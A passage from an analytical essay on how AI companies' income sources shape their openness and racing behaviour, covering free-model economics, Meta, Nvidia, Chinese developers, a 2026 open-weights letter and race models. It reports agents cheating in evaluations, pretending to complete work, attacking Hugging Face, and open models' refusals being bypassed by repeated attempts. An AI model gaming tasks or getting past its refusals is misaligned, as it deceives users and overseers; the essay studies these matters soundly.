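|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Model sales | GPT-6.2 Astra 0.8%, GPT-6.2 Sol 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Model sales | Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, Claude Opus 5.5 4.1%, Claude Opus 5 14.1% |
| Google | Advertising | Gemini 4 Neon 8.0%, Gemini 4 Hydrogen 18.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8% |

The seven models that cheated least often all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and four open-weight models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1%. An open model from Nvidia was among the worst, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

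Google and Nvidia did worse than OpenAI and Anthropic, the opposite of what we would expect if a large retained stake made companies careful about everything. But the results are weak evidence about business models, because models from the same company differ so much. Google's highest rate is almost 55 percentage points above its lowest, while its lowest is only 4 points above that of Anthropic's best models. The estimates are also imprecise: Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Models also differ in age, size and price, any of which could affect how often they cheat.

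The ranking also depends on the test. Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, while Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL did very badly.

A low cheating rate may simply be good business, because a company that depends on selling agents will lose customers if those agents only pretend to do their work. That gives OpenAI and Anthropic a commercial reason to fix this problem, but no reason to delay a launch because of a danger that customers never see. The company whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July now has the lowest cheating rate.

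To isolate the effect of income, researchers would have to follow one company while its income changed and its technology stayed roughly comparable. Anthropic's move to the stock market might offer such a case if the company published how much computing power it used for safety and how often it postponed releases, both before and after the listing.

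## Giving AI models away to sell something else

Nvidia, Meta and several Chinese companies spend large sums on training AI models and then publish the weights for anyone to download and run for free. A company that depends on model sales would find this hard to afford, but one that earns its money elsewhere may recover the cost if the free model raises demand for its other products.

### Substitutes and complements

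Two products are substitutes if customers buy one instead of the other. When beef gets more expensive, for example, people eat more chicken. Two products are complements if customers use them together, like cars and petrol, so demand for one rises when the other gets cheaper. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are substitutes for each other, while an AI model and the chips it runs on are complements.

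Joel Spolsky, a former product manager at Microsoft, drew a business rule from this in his 2002 essay *Strategy Letter V*: "Smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements." A firm commoditises a product by bringing about so much competition between interchangeable versions that the price falls as low as it can go. IBM published the technical details of its personal computer so that many firms could make memory cards and disk drives for it, and these cheap add-ins helped sell more computers. Microsoft then kept the right to license its operating system to other computer makers. Competition among them made computers cheap, which sold more operating systems. The idea is probably older than the essay. *Laws of Tech*, Gwern Branwen's survey of such cases, points to *Information Rules* (1999) by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian.

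### What a free model is worth to a chip seller

Suppose one company sells chips, another sells an AI model, and every customer needs one unit of each. Neither company has production costs. If a chip costs $p$ and the model costs $m$, customers buy $12 - p - m$ units. The chip seller earns $p(12 - p - m)$, which is highest at

$$p = \frac{12 - m}{2}$$

The model seller follows the same rule with the two prices swapped. Both rules hold only if each company charges 4. They then sell 4 units and earn 16 each.

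If the model becomes free, the chip seller raises its price to 6, sells 6 units and earns 36. It would therefore pay up to 20 for a free model to exist. Customers also gain, because a chip and a model together cost them 6 instead of 8.

| | Chip price | Model price | Units sold | Chip seller earns | Model seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies charge | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| An equally good model is free | 6 | 0 | 6 | 36 | 0 |
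| A free model is worth 2 less to customers | 5 | 2 | 5 | 25 | 10 |

The chip seller gains 20, of which 16 is money that the model seller used to earn. The other 4 comes from removing an externality. When the two sellers set prices separately, each ignores how its own high price reduces the other's sales, so together they charge more than the price that would maximize their combined profit. A single company selling both products would also have charged 6 for the pair.

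The chip seller earns its 36 whoever makes the free model, so this income belongs to its retained stake.

The figure of 20 depends on several assumptions that can fail. The last row of the table drops the assumption that the free model is as good as the paid one. If customers value the free model at 2 less, the model seller can still charge 2, and the free model is worth only 9 to the chip seller. Spolsky noticed a similar limit in 2002. Sun Microsystems was giving away its StarOffice programs, but most people kept Microsoft Office because switching is a nuisance even when the new software is free.

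The chip seller also needs market power, the ability to charge more than its costs. If rival chip makers forced chip prices down to cost, customers would get the whole benefit of the free model. If competition had already made models nearly free, one more free model would change little.

Now suppose a rival chip maker serves half of the customers at the same prices. The free model is then worth 10 to each chip maker, including the one that does not pay for it. The chip seller is even worse off if the free software makes it easier for customers to change hardware. Spolsky's cautionary example is again Sun, which made its money on computers but promoted Java, a system for writing programs that run on any manufacturer's machine.

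Finally, training must cost less than the gain, and the company has to pay for it again every time the model goes out of date. A chip seller would also prefer that another company pay for the training. If there is a 60% chance that another company will publish an equally good model, building one is worth only 8 to the chip seller instead of 20.

### Openness without a second product

A developer can have reasons to be open even if it sells only access to its model. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies such a developer, the incumbent, over two periods. A second company, the deployer, adapts the incumbent's model for an application and pays a fee for each unit of use. In the second period an entrant offers a competing model, and the deployer chooses between the two.

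Openness, $\eta$, stands for everything the incumbent publishes that makes its model easier to adapt, from documentation to the weights themselves. If the deployer puts in effort $Q$, it earns $\theta Q$ from its users, pays the incumbent $wQ$ in fees and bears an adaptation cost of $cQ^2/(1+\eta)$. Its best choice is

$$Q = \frac{(1+\eta)(\theta - w)}{2c}$$

so a lower fee and greater openness both lead to more use of the model.

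In the second period, what the incumbent has published also helps the deployer to adapt the entrant's model, because it can reuse tools and settings. This divides the cost of switching by $1+\eta$. On the other side is the experience that the deployer has gained with the incumbent's model, which divides the cost of staying by $1+kQ$, where $k$ measures how strongly past use helps. If the two developers offer the same terms, the deployer stays when

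$$kQ \ge \eta$$

The incumbent has three sensible plans. Under Harvest, it publishes everything, charges the high fee and accepts losing the deployer. Under Defend, it charges the high fee and publishes only as much as it can without losing the deployer. Under Dominate, it charges a low fee, which increases use and experience, so it can publish more and still keep the deployer.

For one of their illustrations, Xu and colleagues set $\theta = 5$, $c = 1$, fees of 2.5 or 0.5 and a maximum openness of 1.5. Their formulas then give the incumbent these total profits:

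| Strength of learning, $k$ | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.81 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.5 |
| 0.20 | 7.81 | 7.92 | 7.16 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | 9.00 | 1.29 |

At $k = 0.10$, an incumbent that charged the high fee could keep the deployer only by cutting openness to 0.14, which would lose it too much business in the first period. At 0.20, the future income is large enough that the incumbent restricts openness sharply. At 0.25, it can keep the deployer while being substantially open again. A developer can therefore choose full openness when it expects to lose its customers, and substantial openness when it is confident of keeping them.

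A law requiring full openness would lead the incumbent in the last row to return to Harvest and raise its fee. The deployer's first-period effort would then fall from 5.1 to 3.1. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if the loss exceeds the later benefit of a rival model that is easier to adapt. With the numbers above, the later benefit is larger, so this example is not an openness trap.

In this game, the deployer pays the incumbent's fee even when everything is public, as a customer would if it wanted the developer to run the AI model for it. But anyone who has downloaded the weights can also rent computing power from another company, and competition between hosts would push the fee down. The game also assumes that the incumbent's and the entrant's AI models are about equally capable.

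*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) builds on the previous section's game between a generalist and a specialist by letting the generalist choose how open its model is. As openness rises, the generalist gives up its share of the revenue in exchange for a better reputation, and users take on the cost of running the model. Without regulation, its choice depends largely on how capable the model is. The generalist tends to close a strong model, which sells well without a specialist's improvements. It partly opens a weak one, because few customers would pay to use it unless specialists could improve it cheaply.

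Qiu and colleagues find the same pattern in actual releases, where closed models are several months ahead of open ones. The gap could exist because the richest developers prefer closed models. Google's releases are better evidence, because the same company publishes weaker models and keeps its stronger ones closed.

Their result suggests a way to tell why a company gives its models away. A company that does so to sell a complement wants the free model to be as good as possible, since a small gap in quality cut the chip seller's gain from 20 to 9. One that does so because its models do not sell will close them again when they improve.

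### Nvidia

Nvidia comes closest to the chip seller in the example. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight models, according to *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？* (吕, 2026), a report from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The money covers the models, computing infrastructure, research staff and support for developers who build on Nvidia's hardware.

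The programme costs $5.2 billion a year. If Nvidia keeps 70 cents of every extra dollar of sales, the programme pays for itself once it raises Nvidia's chip sales by $7.4 billion a year. That is less than 6% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year that ended in January 2025, which was about $130 billion.

Nvidia also publishes the training code for its Nemotron models and as much of the training data as it legally can. *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, explains this as an attempt to get many companies to train their own models, since all of them would need chips. But the post doubts that the plan will work, because training is becoming more expensive and complicated, and fewer companies may want to do it. To keep up for decades, open models would have to bring in rewards in proportion to what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from their models. The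 post considers it most likely that open models will settle into specialised work, such as repetitive business tasks on private data, while closed models keep the most valuable markets. Nvidia would then be closer to the table row with a gain of 9.

Nvidia may care about standards as well as demand. 吕 thinks it is using open models to make its hardware the industry standard, which would protect its pricing power. If a good free model ran best on another company's chips, a company that only wanted more demand for AI might not mind much, but one defending a standard would see the model as a threat.

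Chip sales explain Nvidia's support for open models better than national policy does. Nvidia presents that support as a matter of American leadership, yet its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called Chinese open models "excellent", as Fortune (2026) reports. He would probably not praise them if national leadership were the main motive. Nvidia gains from any free model that runs on its chips, wherever the model comes from.

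Nvidia's spending on its own models will be the most informative evidence of why it gives them away. If other companies' free models become good enough, a company that only wants to sell chips should spend less on its own. If Nvidia spends more instead, it probably also wants to be a leading model developer or to steer which hardware people use.

### Meta

Meta released its first Llama model in February 2023 and became the best-known American publisher of open weights. In 2025 it founded Meta Superintelligence Labs. The group's first model, Muse Spark, was closed, although Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that open models would follow, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Four months later Meta partly returned to open weights.

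| Date | Model | How Meta released it |
|---|---|---|
| From February 2023 | Llama | Open weights |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 5 August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed, with paid access |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer, for laptops | Open weights |
| 15 October 2026 | Muse Spark Open | Open weights of Muse Spark 1.2 |
| By October 2026 | Muse Wonder, a stronger model | Closed |

In a 6,500-word essay published alongside Muse Glimmer, Zuckerberg argues that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models should be the best in the world (Nolan, 2026, *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*).

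Meta makes most of its money from advertising, and nobody has to buy an AI model to advertise on Instagram, so its complement motive is weaker than Nvidia's. Cheap AI might still help Meta indirectly, for instance by making advertisements cheaper for small businesses to produce. Netscape is a closer parallel. It published the code of its web browser even though Microsoft's browser was already free. Spolsky explains this as a way to stop Microsoft from monopolizing browsers and then making the web more expensive for everyone. Similarly, Meta needs AI models for its own products, and open models protect it from having to buy them from two or three rivals.

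Another explanation is that Meta was behind. Nolan suggests it may be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. But Meta was also behind in April, when it kept Muse Spark closed. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that the model did well on some health and image tests but fell short in coding and agentic work. Being behind therefore cannot by itself explain both decisions. Perhaps Meta first tried to compete with the model sellers and then changed its mind. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* gives a possible reason for the change: the cost of running AI had surged, and business customers wanted control over their models.

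Meta may also want to hurt its rivals. Interconnects predicted that publishing Muse Spark 1.2 would severely slow OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue growth. This motive is easy to confuse with the complement motive, because the chip seller's gain in the pricing example came mostly at the model seller's expense. But Meta has no chips to sell at a higher price when models become free. It gains from its rivals' losses only if they then compete less with it for users, staff or computing power.

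Meta's recent history does not fit well with the common explanation that firms release models openly to recruit researchers, many of whom like to publish their work. Open Magazine's *Meta Unveils Muse Spark as Mark Zuckerberg Bets Big on AI Reset* reports that Meta hired Alexandr Wang, who leads its AI work, under a $14.3 billion deal with his company Scale AI, and offered some engineers hundreds of millions of dollars. The first model these hires produced was closed. Data on job offers would help test the explanation. If openness attracts researchers, more of them should have accepted Meta's offers after August at the same pay.

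Meta also sells access to its models, which brings it closer to the developer studied by Xu and colleagues. DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.2 and Muse Code* implies that, at the release of Muse Spark 1.2, a million tokens (pieces of text) of output cost \$4.25, or \$0.20 if the customer let Meta use the exchange to train future models. Meta therefore wants outside users at least partly for their data. It gets neither data nor fees from people who run a model themselves. Yet Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) advertised the open version as one that works on an Apple desktop computer, which is hard to explain as a way to sell hosting.

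Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder closed is evidence against the idea that it gives models away only to sell complementary products. Qiu and colleagues would expect this decision from a company with a stronger model. Wang gave security and performance as the reasons, according to Kitson (2026), in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*. Meta's treatment of Muse Wonder once it has a successor should help to show which reason matters. If Meta then publishes Muse Wonder without better safeguards or new evidence that the model is safe, the wish to sell its best model was probably more important than security.

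### Chinese developers

Alibaba publishes its Qwen models and sells a complement, the cloud service where companies pay to run them. Xu and colleagues use Alibaba as their main example. By August 2026, developers had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Qwen models on Hugging Face. This shows that many developers use the models, but to test the complement motive, one would need to know how many Qwen users rent Alibaba's computers and whether they would have done so without the free weights.

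DeepSeek and Moonshot have no cloud business of Alibaba's size, but they may give their models away because they are short of computing power. In July 2026 Moonshot stopped taking new consumer subscriptions because of such a shortage, according to a headline in Yicai. A company that cannot serve more customers loses little when other companies run its model for them, and the wider use makes it better known.

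Openness also helps a newcomer win trust. A foreign bank may not want to send its data to a company in China, but it can run a downloaded model on its own machines. This would give a Chinese developer a reason to stay open even after catching up, at least until foreign customers trusted it enough to use its hosted service.

The Chinese government also favours openness, and Fortune notes that Xi Jinping's public statements resemble those of the American companies. If Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models openly, the timing would help show whether the cause was government policy or business. Commercial reasons would be likely if each company closed its best model when that model became strong enough to sell. If strong and weak developers all closed theirs in the same month, the government was probably involved.

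### The open-weights letter of July 2026

In the summer of 2026, companies had to take a public position on open weights. In July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The US government was considering action against Chinese developers, which officials accused of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), Kimi K3 prompted the American industry to defend open models.

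On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Nvidia hosts. They asked policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models and to give start-ups and researchers more computing power. They acknowledged that nobody can withdraw weights once they are published, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need capable models too. The first signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Dell, Palantir, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. None of the 25 sold access to a closed frontier model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

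So far, each company's source of income has predicted its position very well. Chip and computer makers gain from every additional model. Microsoft owns a large share of OpenAI, but it also rents out computing power to users of any model, and 吕 interprets its signature as a hedge. The investment firms Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator back start-ups that could not afford to train a large model. 吕 attributes the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic to their plans to go public at valuations that depend on closed models.

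OpenAI and Google then signed the letter over the weekend, Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Only days before, on 22 July, Axios had published *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). By 3 August, Microsoft's copy of the letter listed more than 270 names, including Amazon, AMD, Intel and SpaceX, but not Anthropic or Apple.

Google's signature is compatible with its business, since it rents out computing power and publishes some models of its own. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by income because, although it had released open-weight models in August 2025, it still relied on closed ones. But the letter did not oblige anyone to publish anything, so signing it required little and may have won goodwill among developers. A signature is therefore weaker evidence of a company's motives than the models it publishes.

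Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign the letter. Critics saw a commercial motive. The Next Web quotes one who wrote that open weights compete "with their corporate economic strategy", but it also notes that Amodei has made the same safety argument for years. In a statement on Anthropic's website, Amodei replied that the company had never asked for a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He fears that wide access would help attackers more in biology, because an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly while a vaccine campaign takes years.

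Anthropic's beliefs and its financial interests both favored refusing to sign, so the refusal does not show which mattered more. Amodei's opposition to a ban is more informative, because he acknowledges that banning Chinese open models would protect American AI companies from competition. But he supports limits on chip exports and action against large-scale distillation, which would also hold back Chinese competitors. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. If an open model as capable as Anthropic's own passed such tests and Anthropic still wanted to restrict it, the commercial explanation would be much more convincing.

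## What free models do to speed and safety in the race

Every other developer has to compete with a free product, whether Nvidia publishes a model to sell chips or Meta publishes one to catch up. This affects the race in several ways, some of which counteract each other.

| What a free model does | Effect on speed | Effect on risk |
|---|---|---|
| Reduces what the winner can earn from models | Slower | Lower |
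| Reduces what a loser can earn from models | Faster | Higher |
| Speeds up diffusion, the flow of knowledge from the leader to laggards | Faster if it creates a near tie, slower if it makes a lead impossible | Rises and falls with speed |
| Lets new developers enter | Faster in most cases | Higher |
| Leaves closed developers with less money | Slower if they cut research | Higher if they cut safety work |
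| Lets outsiders study the model | Little | Lower |
| Stays available for good | None | Higher if the model turns out to be dangerous |

### Which income a free model destroys

One argument for free models is that they make the race less worth winning. In Gan's model, though, the pressure to hurry depends on the ratio of the prize to the retained stake, so it matters which of the two a free model reduces more. Suppose the retained stake starts at 1 and each reduction is by two thirds. Gan's calibration then gives these results:

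| What the free model reduces | Prize | Retained stake | Research share | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Only the prize | 1 | 1 | 8% | 49% |
| Both | 1 | 1/3 | 50% | 75% |
| Only the retained stake | 3 | 1/3 | 95% | 81% |

Google is probably closest to the second row. A free model lowers what Google could earn by selling the best model, but companies will still pay to advertise in its search results. A company that sells only models, such as Anthropic, may be closer to the last row. If it lost the race, it would have to rely on income from its second-best models, which compete most directly with free ones. The same free model could therefore lead Google to slow down and Anthropic to speed up.

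Free models can also lead a closed developer to release its next model sooner. Suppose the developer earns 10 a month from its current model and would earn 12 a month from the successor. Releasing the successor a month earlier adds 2 to its income, but adds 12 if a free model has already wiped out the income from the current model.

### How investors reacted to two free models

Share prices offer some evidence of what free models cost companies that sell access to their own. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) compares two launches by Chinese developers whose models came close to the frontier. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, chose a window of a few days for each launch and measured the change in closing price from the first day to the last.

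| | DeepSeek R1, 24–27 January 2025 | Kimi K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 index | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Zhipu | no data | −35.1% |

The American market fell equally both times, but different companies lost the most. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of output, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview, and reported very low training costs. Investors concluded that AI would need fewer chips. In the previous section's example, the chip seller gains when a model becomes free, but the example assumes that every customer needs one chip. R1 seemed to do the same work with less computing power. Nvidia's later sales fit the example better than its share price did. Sales rose from $44 billion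 in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, although cheap models were one of many possible reasons.

Running a standard set of tests on Kimi K3 cost only 29% less than on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, because Kimi K3 cost half as much per output token but used a lot of tokens. Taboga therefore interprets the launch as news that there was another supplier at roughly existing prices. Shares in Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese developers with little income besides models, fell most. Shares in Alibaba, which also develops models but has other large businesses, hardly moved. The Anthropic futures fell by less than the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100, which lost 3.1%.

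If the launch caused these movements, investors expected it to hurt weak model sellers much more than the leaders. In Gan's terms, that looks more like a loss of retained stake, which would speed up the race, than a smaller prize. But Zhipu had the highest-scoring open-weight model until that week, so its shares may also have fallen because its chance of winning had dropped.

The study is weak evidence. Taboga reports unadjusted returns and does not try to isolate the effect of either launch. The July window also included company earnings, a wider fall in chip shares and a renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran. The figures for Anthropic and OpenAI come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can distort prices. Moonshot had only promised to publish Kimi K3's weights by then, so investors may have reacted more to a new competitor than to a free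 model.

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes customers' requests on to many developers' models. The share of its traffic handled by the closed models of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, but total traffic grew about a hundredfold, so the traffic to those models still grew almost fortyfold. Taboga argues that customers pay for more than weights, including tools, computing power, support and a company they can hold to a contract. However, more traffic does not guarantee more profit. The industry analysts Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, describe a widespread fear that good free models will turn AI models into a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading developers' margins.

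Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook Kimi K3, a few days after K3's launch. Some commentators suspect that American companies keep finished models in reserve for such occasions, though Taboga notes that no public evidence confirms this. Training a frontier model takes longer than a few days, so K3's launch could at most have brought forward the release of Opus 5, not sped up the research behind it.

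### If every firm published its findings at once

Free models might also slow the race by making it impossible for any firm to stay ahead. In Gan's ideal case, every firm publishes its capability findings immediately, so all firms work from one shared frontier. Progress depends on $z$, the average of the firms' research shares.

If one of three firms raises its research share by 3 percentage points, the average rises by 1 point and all three firms arrive earlier by the same amount. The firm gains no ground on its rivals, so research is no longer a contest between them, and each still has a one-in-three chance of winning the prize.

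Publication also removes the hazard externality. With separate frontiers, a firm that speeds up gets the whole benefit of its own earlier arrival but counts only its third of the industry's hazard. With a shared frontier, its extra research has only a third of the effect on its arrival date, because its rivals' research matters just as much. The benefit and the danger shrink by the same factor. If $\tau$ is the number of months that a small increase in research saves and $H'$ is the hazard that it adds, the firm's payoff changes in proportion to

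$$\frac{1}{N}\left[r\,\tau(z) - H'(z)\right]$$

The bracket is zero when $H'/\tau$, the value of a month, equals the discount rate $r$. This is also the condition for the common rule, so the firms slow to the pace that rule would set, even though nobody enforces it.

Firms in a near tie hurry because a little more effort can put them ahead. Under instant publication, no amount of effort can put a firm ahead, so this result is consistent with the earlier finding that near ties are dangerous.

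Firms might even go slower than the common rule. Gan assumes that research has no downside for a firm beyond its effects on timing and danger. If research also takes computing power away from paying customers, each firm will prefer to let the others do it.

### Late releases

Gan notes that a firm which publishes after a delay keeps its head start for that long, which brings back part of the contest. When firms are nearly level, the delay may bring back almost all of it. Suppose three firms are within a month of each other and each publishes its findings after four months. By then, each firm's rivals have made the same discoveries, so a firm that gets a week ahead still enjoys the full advantage of that week. The publication rule only prevents leads of more than four months, and at Gan's value for decisiveness, a four-month lead over two level rivals already raises a firm's chance of winning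 from 33% to 40%. Real firms explore different ideas, so late findings can still be useful to them, but much less than immediate ones.

Estimates of the actual delay vary with the test. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures how many days open models take to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks the models can handle. CAISI, a US government centre that evaluates AI models, found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026.

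The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) that the hacking skills of Zhipu's open model GLM-5.2 were four months behind those of closed models on short tasks and almost seven months behind in simulated attacks on a company's network. For most of 2025, AISI had measured gaps of 6 to 10 months. However, the closed models that GLM-5.2 matched were older than two from April 2026 that showed a sharp jump in hacking skills, and AISI does not predict how soon open models will make a similar jump. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a different index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, and the newer GLM-5.3, so the two results do not show whether the gap has widened.

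All these estimates compare released models. If closed developers use their newest models internally before launch, free models are further behind the real frontier.

### Weights without findings

Gan's result depends on firms sharing findings about how to build the next model. Publishing weights lets anyone run and modify a finished model, but a firm that keeps its methods private can still get ahead with its next one. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full account of its training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

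Weights are nevertheless more useful to a laggard than the answers of a closed model. A laggard that trains on those answers learns what the original does when all goes well. Taboga points out that small errors then add up over a long task. If the copy has a 1% chance of straying from the original's path at each step, it will stray at least once in 10% of ten-step tasks and 63% of hundred-step tasks, and it has not learned how to recover. Weights include whatever ability the original has to recover. They can therefore bring a laggard within a few months of a leader that still keeps its research private, and a gap that small makes firms hurry.

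Publishing safety findings, by contrast, helps rivals to be careful without helping them to go faster. In Gan's calibration, if firms learn 25% more from each month of safety research, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 66%. It would fall to 63% if the firms kept their old speed, but they use part of the improvement to race faster.

### Publication by some firms and in some countries

On 1 September 2026, the four highest-scoring models in the ranking that Mozilla cites were closed and the next four were open. Leading firms with closed models can combine what the laggards publish with their own private results, which the laggards cannot see. Openness among laggards therefore does little to stop the leader from staying ahead, and it may make the leader's research cheaper. If a leader published everything while its rivals kept their results private, the rivals would have the advantage,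 so every leader has a reason to wait for the others to publish first.

Foreign developers raise the same problem. Gan's model covers only domestic firms and leaves out what foreign rivals learn from their findings. If all American firms published their results, a Chinese firm could use them and keep its own work private. It could then get ahead of the American firms, and the race would resume. Gan notes that firms could avoid this only by limiting foreign access, which they could hardly do while publishing on the open internet.

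### New developers and less money for safety

A start-up that begins with a free model saves most of the cost of building one. If it then joined the frontier firms, it would add to the danger in Gan's calibration. But most companies that adapt a free model for their own customers never try to build a better model than OpenAI's, since that takes far more computing power. Free models therefore probably add few firms to the frontier, even though they add many competitors for customers.

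Lower income could do more damage if closed developers responded by cutting safety work first. When safety knowledge grows a quarter more slowly in Gan's calibration, racing firms put 95% of their computing power, the maximum, into research, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75% to 89%. A firm that also cut capability research would at least slow down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that extra resources can make a crowded race less safe, which suggests that losing income could sometimes make it safer. No public data show which budget AI companies cut first when prices fall.

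### Models that nobody can withdraw

Gan counts only the danger from the competing firms' own systems, but anyone with enough computing power can run published weights. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, argued that a developer cannot undo such a release. The developer cannot make users install a safer version, and people who want to misuse the model have good reason to keep the original.

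A closed developer can monitor requests, block dangerous ones and ban users. With open weights, the main safeguard left is training the model to refuse, which AISI notes that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but a few repeated attempts got past the refusal. GLM-5.2 resisted attempts to trick it better than other Chinese open models did, but CAISI notes that people who run it themselves can still get around its safeguards.

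Open models are also cheap to use for cyberattacks. One long run against AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek V4 Pro didn't get as far.

Attackers have started to use open models. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency attributes the attacks' low cost largely to widely available hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Its statement does not show how many attacks would have happened without open models, because attackers can do similar things with illegal access to closed ones. The agency also says that the attackers exploit no new weaknesses and that ordinary good security would prevent nearly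 all the attacks it has seen. The evidence so far shows faster and cheaper crime, which is much less severe than the catastrophe in game-theoretic models of AI races.

### The case for open release

Nobody can withdraw an open model, which is also a reason to use one. Users know that no supplier can change or discontinue it, and they can keep their data on their own machines. Mozilla gives examples of users whom a commercial developer might never have served, such as a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language and East African farmers who diagnose cassava disease on a phone without a signal.

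Open weights also help safety research. AISI's researchers use them for work that needs access to a model's internals. Seger and colleagues, who advise against releasing some highly capable models, agree that openness allows outside oversight and spreads control over AI more widely. They suggest giving selected researchers access to closed models instead, but someone has to select them, and a company may not choose its harshest critics. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC also expected open models to make it easier to build tools for both cyber defence and attack.

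Free models may also make losing the race less frightening. A government or company that uses AI without selling it cares mainly about having access. If it can always download a system a few months behind the best, it loses less when a rival wins. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, this means lower enmity, which reduces the chance of disaster. This is the best argument that free models calm a race between countries, and it holds even if the releases are late and partial. It fails if countries believe that a lead of a few months would be decisive.

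Whether to release a model openly depends partly on how quickly defenders can respond to misuse. Suppose an open model brings benefits of 10 a month for a year, and a closed version only 6 because fewer people can use it. After a month, someone may discover a use that causes damage of 100 a month. The closed developer would then withdraw its model, while the open one would go on causing damage for the remaining eleven months. Open release is better if the chance of such a discovery is below about 4.6%. If defenders could end the damage within three months, the limit would rise to about 21%. People who agree about how dangerous a model is can therefore still disagree about releasing it, because they expect defenders to respond at different speeds.

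### When free models slow the race

Gan's mechanism works only if the leading firms themselves share their research before any of them can build a useful lead. If leads are shorter than a month, as CA23 claims, the firms would have to publish within weeks. No leading developer does this, and the best free models are three to eight months behind. Open weights are therefore unlikely, in late 2026, to slow the leaders by making a lead impossible.

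Late releases can still slow a firm if they reduce its prize more than its retained stake. This is most likely for companies with large businesses outside AI that a rival's AI would not destroy. For a company that depends on model sales, free models are more likely to speed up the race, because they threaten the income it would fall back on and make its current model obsolete sooner. They also speed it up when they bring laggards close to a leader that keeps its research private, and this problem gets worse if the leader slows down.

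The delay that weakens Gan's mechanism also helps security. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can fix weaknesses before everyone has similar tools. Publishing weights sooner would shorten that time and still leave the leaders' research private. The leading firms could come closer to Gan's ideal by sharing capability findings with each other immediately and releasing weights publicly only after defenders had prepared. They would then have to keep the findings from foreign rivals and trust each other not to hold anything back.

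## What happens when the leading firm slows down

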